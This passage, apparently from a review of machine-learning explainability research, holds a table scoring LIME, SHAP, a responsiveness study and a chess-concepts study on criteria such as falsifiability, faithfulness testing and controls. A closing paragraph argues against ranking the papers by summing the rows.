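| Paper | Precise objective | Falsifiable claim | Faithfulness test | Concrete use | Evaluation in context | AI-only or placebo control | Attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues (LIME) | Partly: neighbourhood unexplained | Yes | Yes, on simple models | Yes: choosing a model | Partly: online workers and students | No | Not estimated, but easy to calculate |
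| Lundberg and Lee (SHAP) | Partly: exact formula, unclear purpose | Yes, for agreement with people | Partly: proofs and 20 images | No | No | No | No |
| Cheon and colleagues (responsiveness) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by trying every change | Yes: refusal letters | No people | No people | Yes: share of applicants a list could help |
| Schut and colleagues (chess concepts) | Partly: exact for the network, vague for people | Yes | Partly: separates good lines from worse ones | Yes: teaching experts | Mostly: real experts, but puzzles | Only for the AI student | Yes: 25% correct at the start |

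Adding up the entries in each row would be a poor way to rank the papers. Cheon and colleagues do best on the first four questions, and their lack of participants affects only the claim that better lists protect consumers, not their finding about what SHAP's lists contain. But Schut and colleagues need a control, because their central claim is about what the grandmasters learned.
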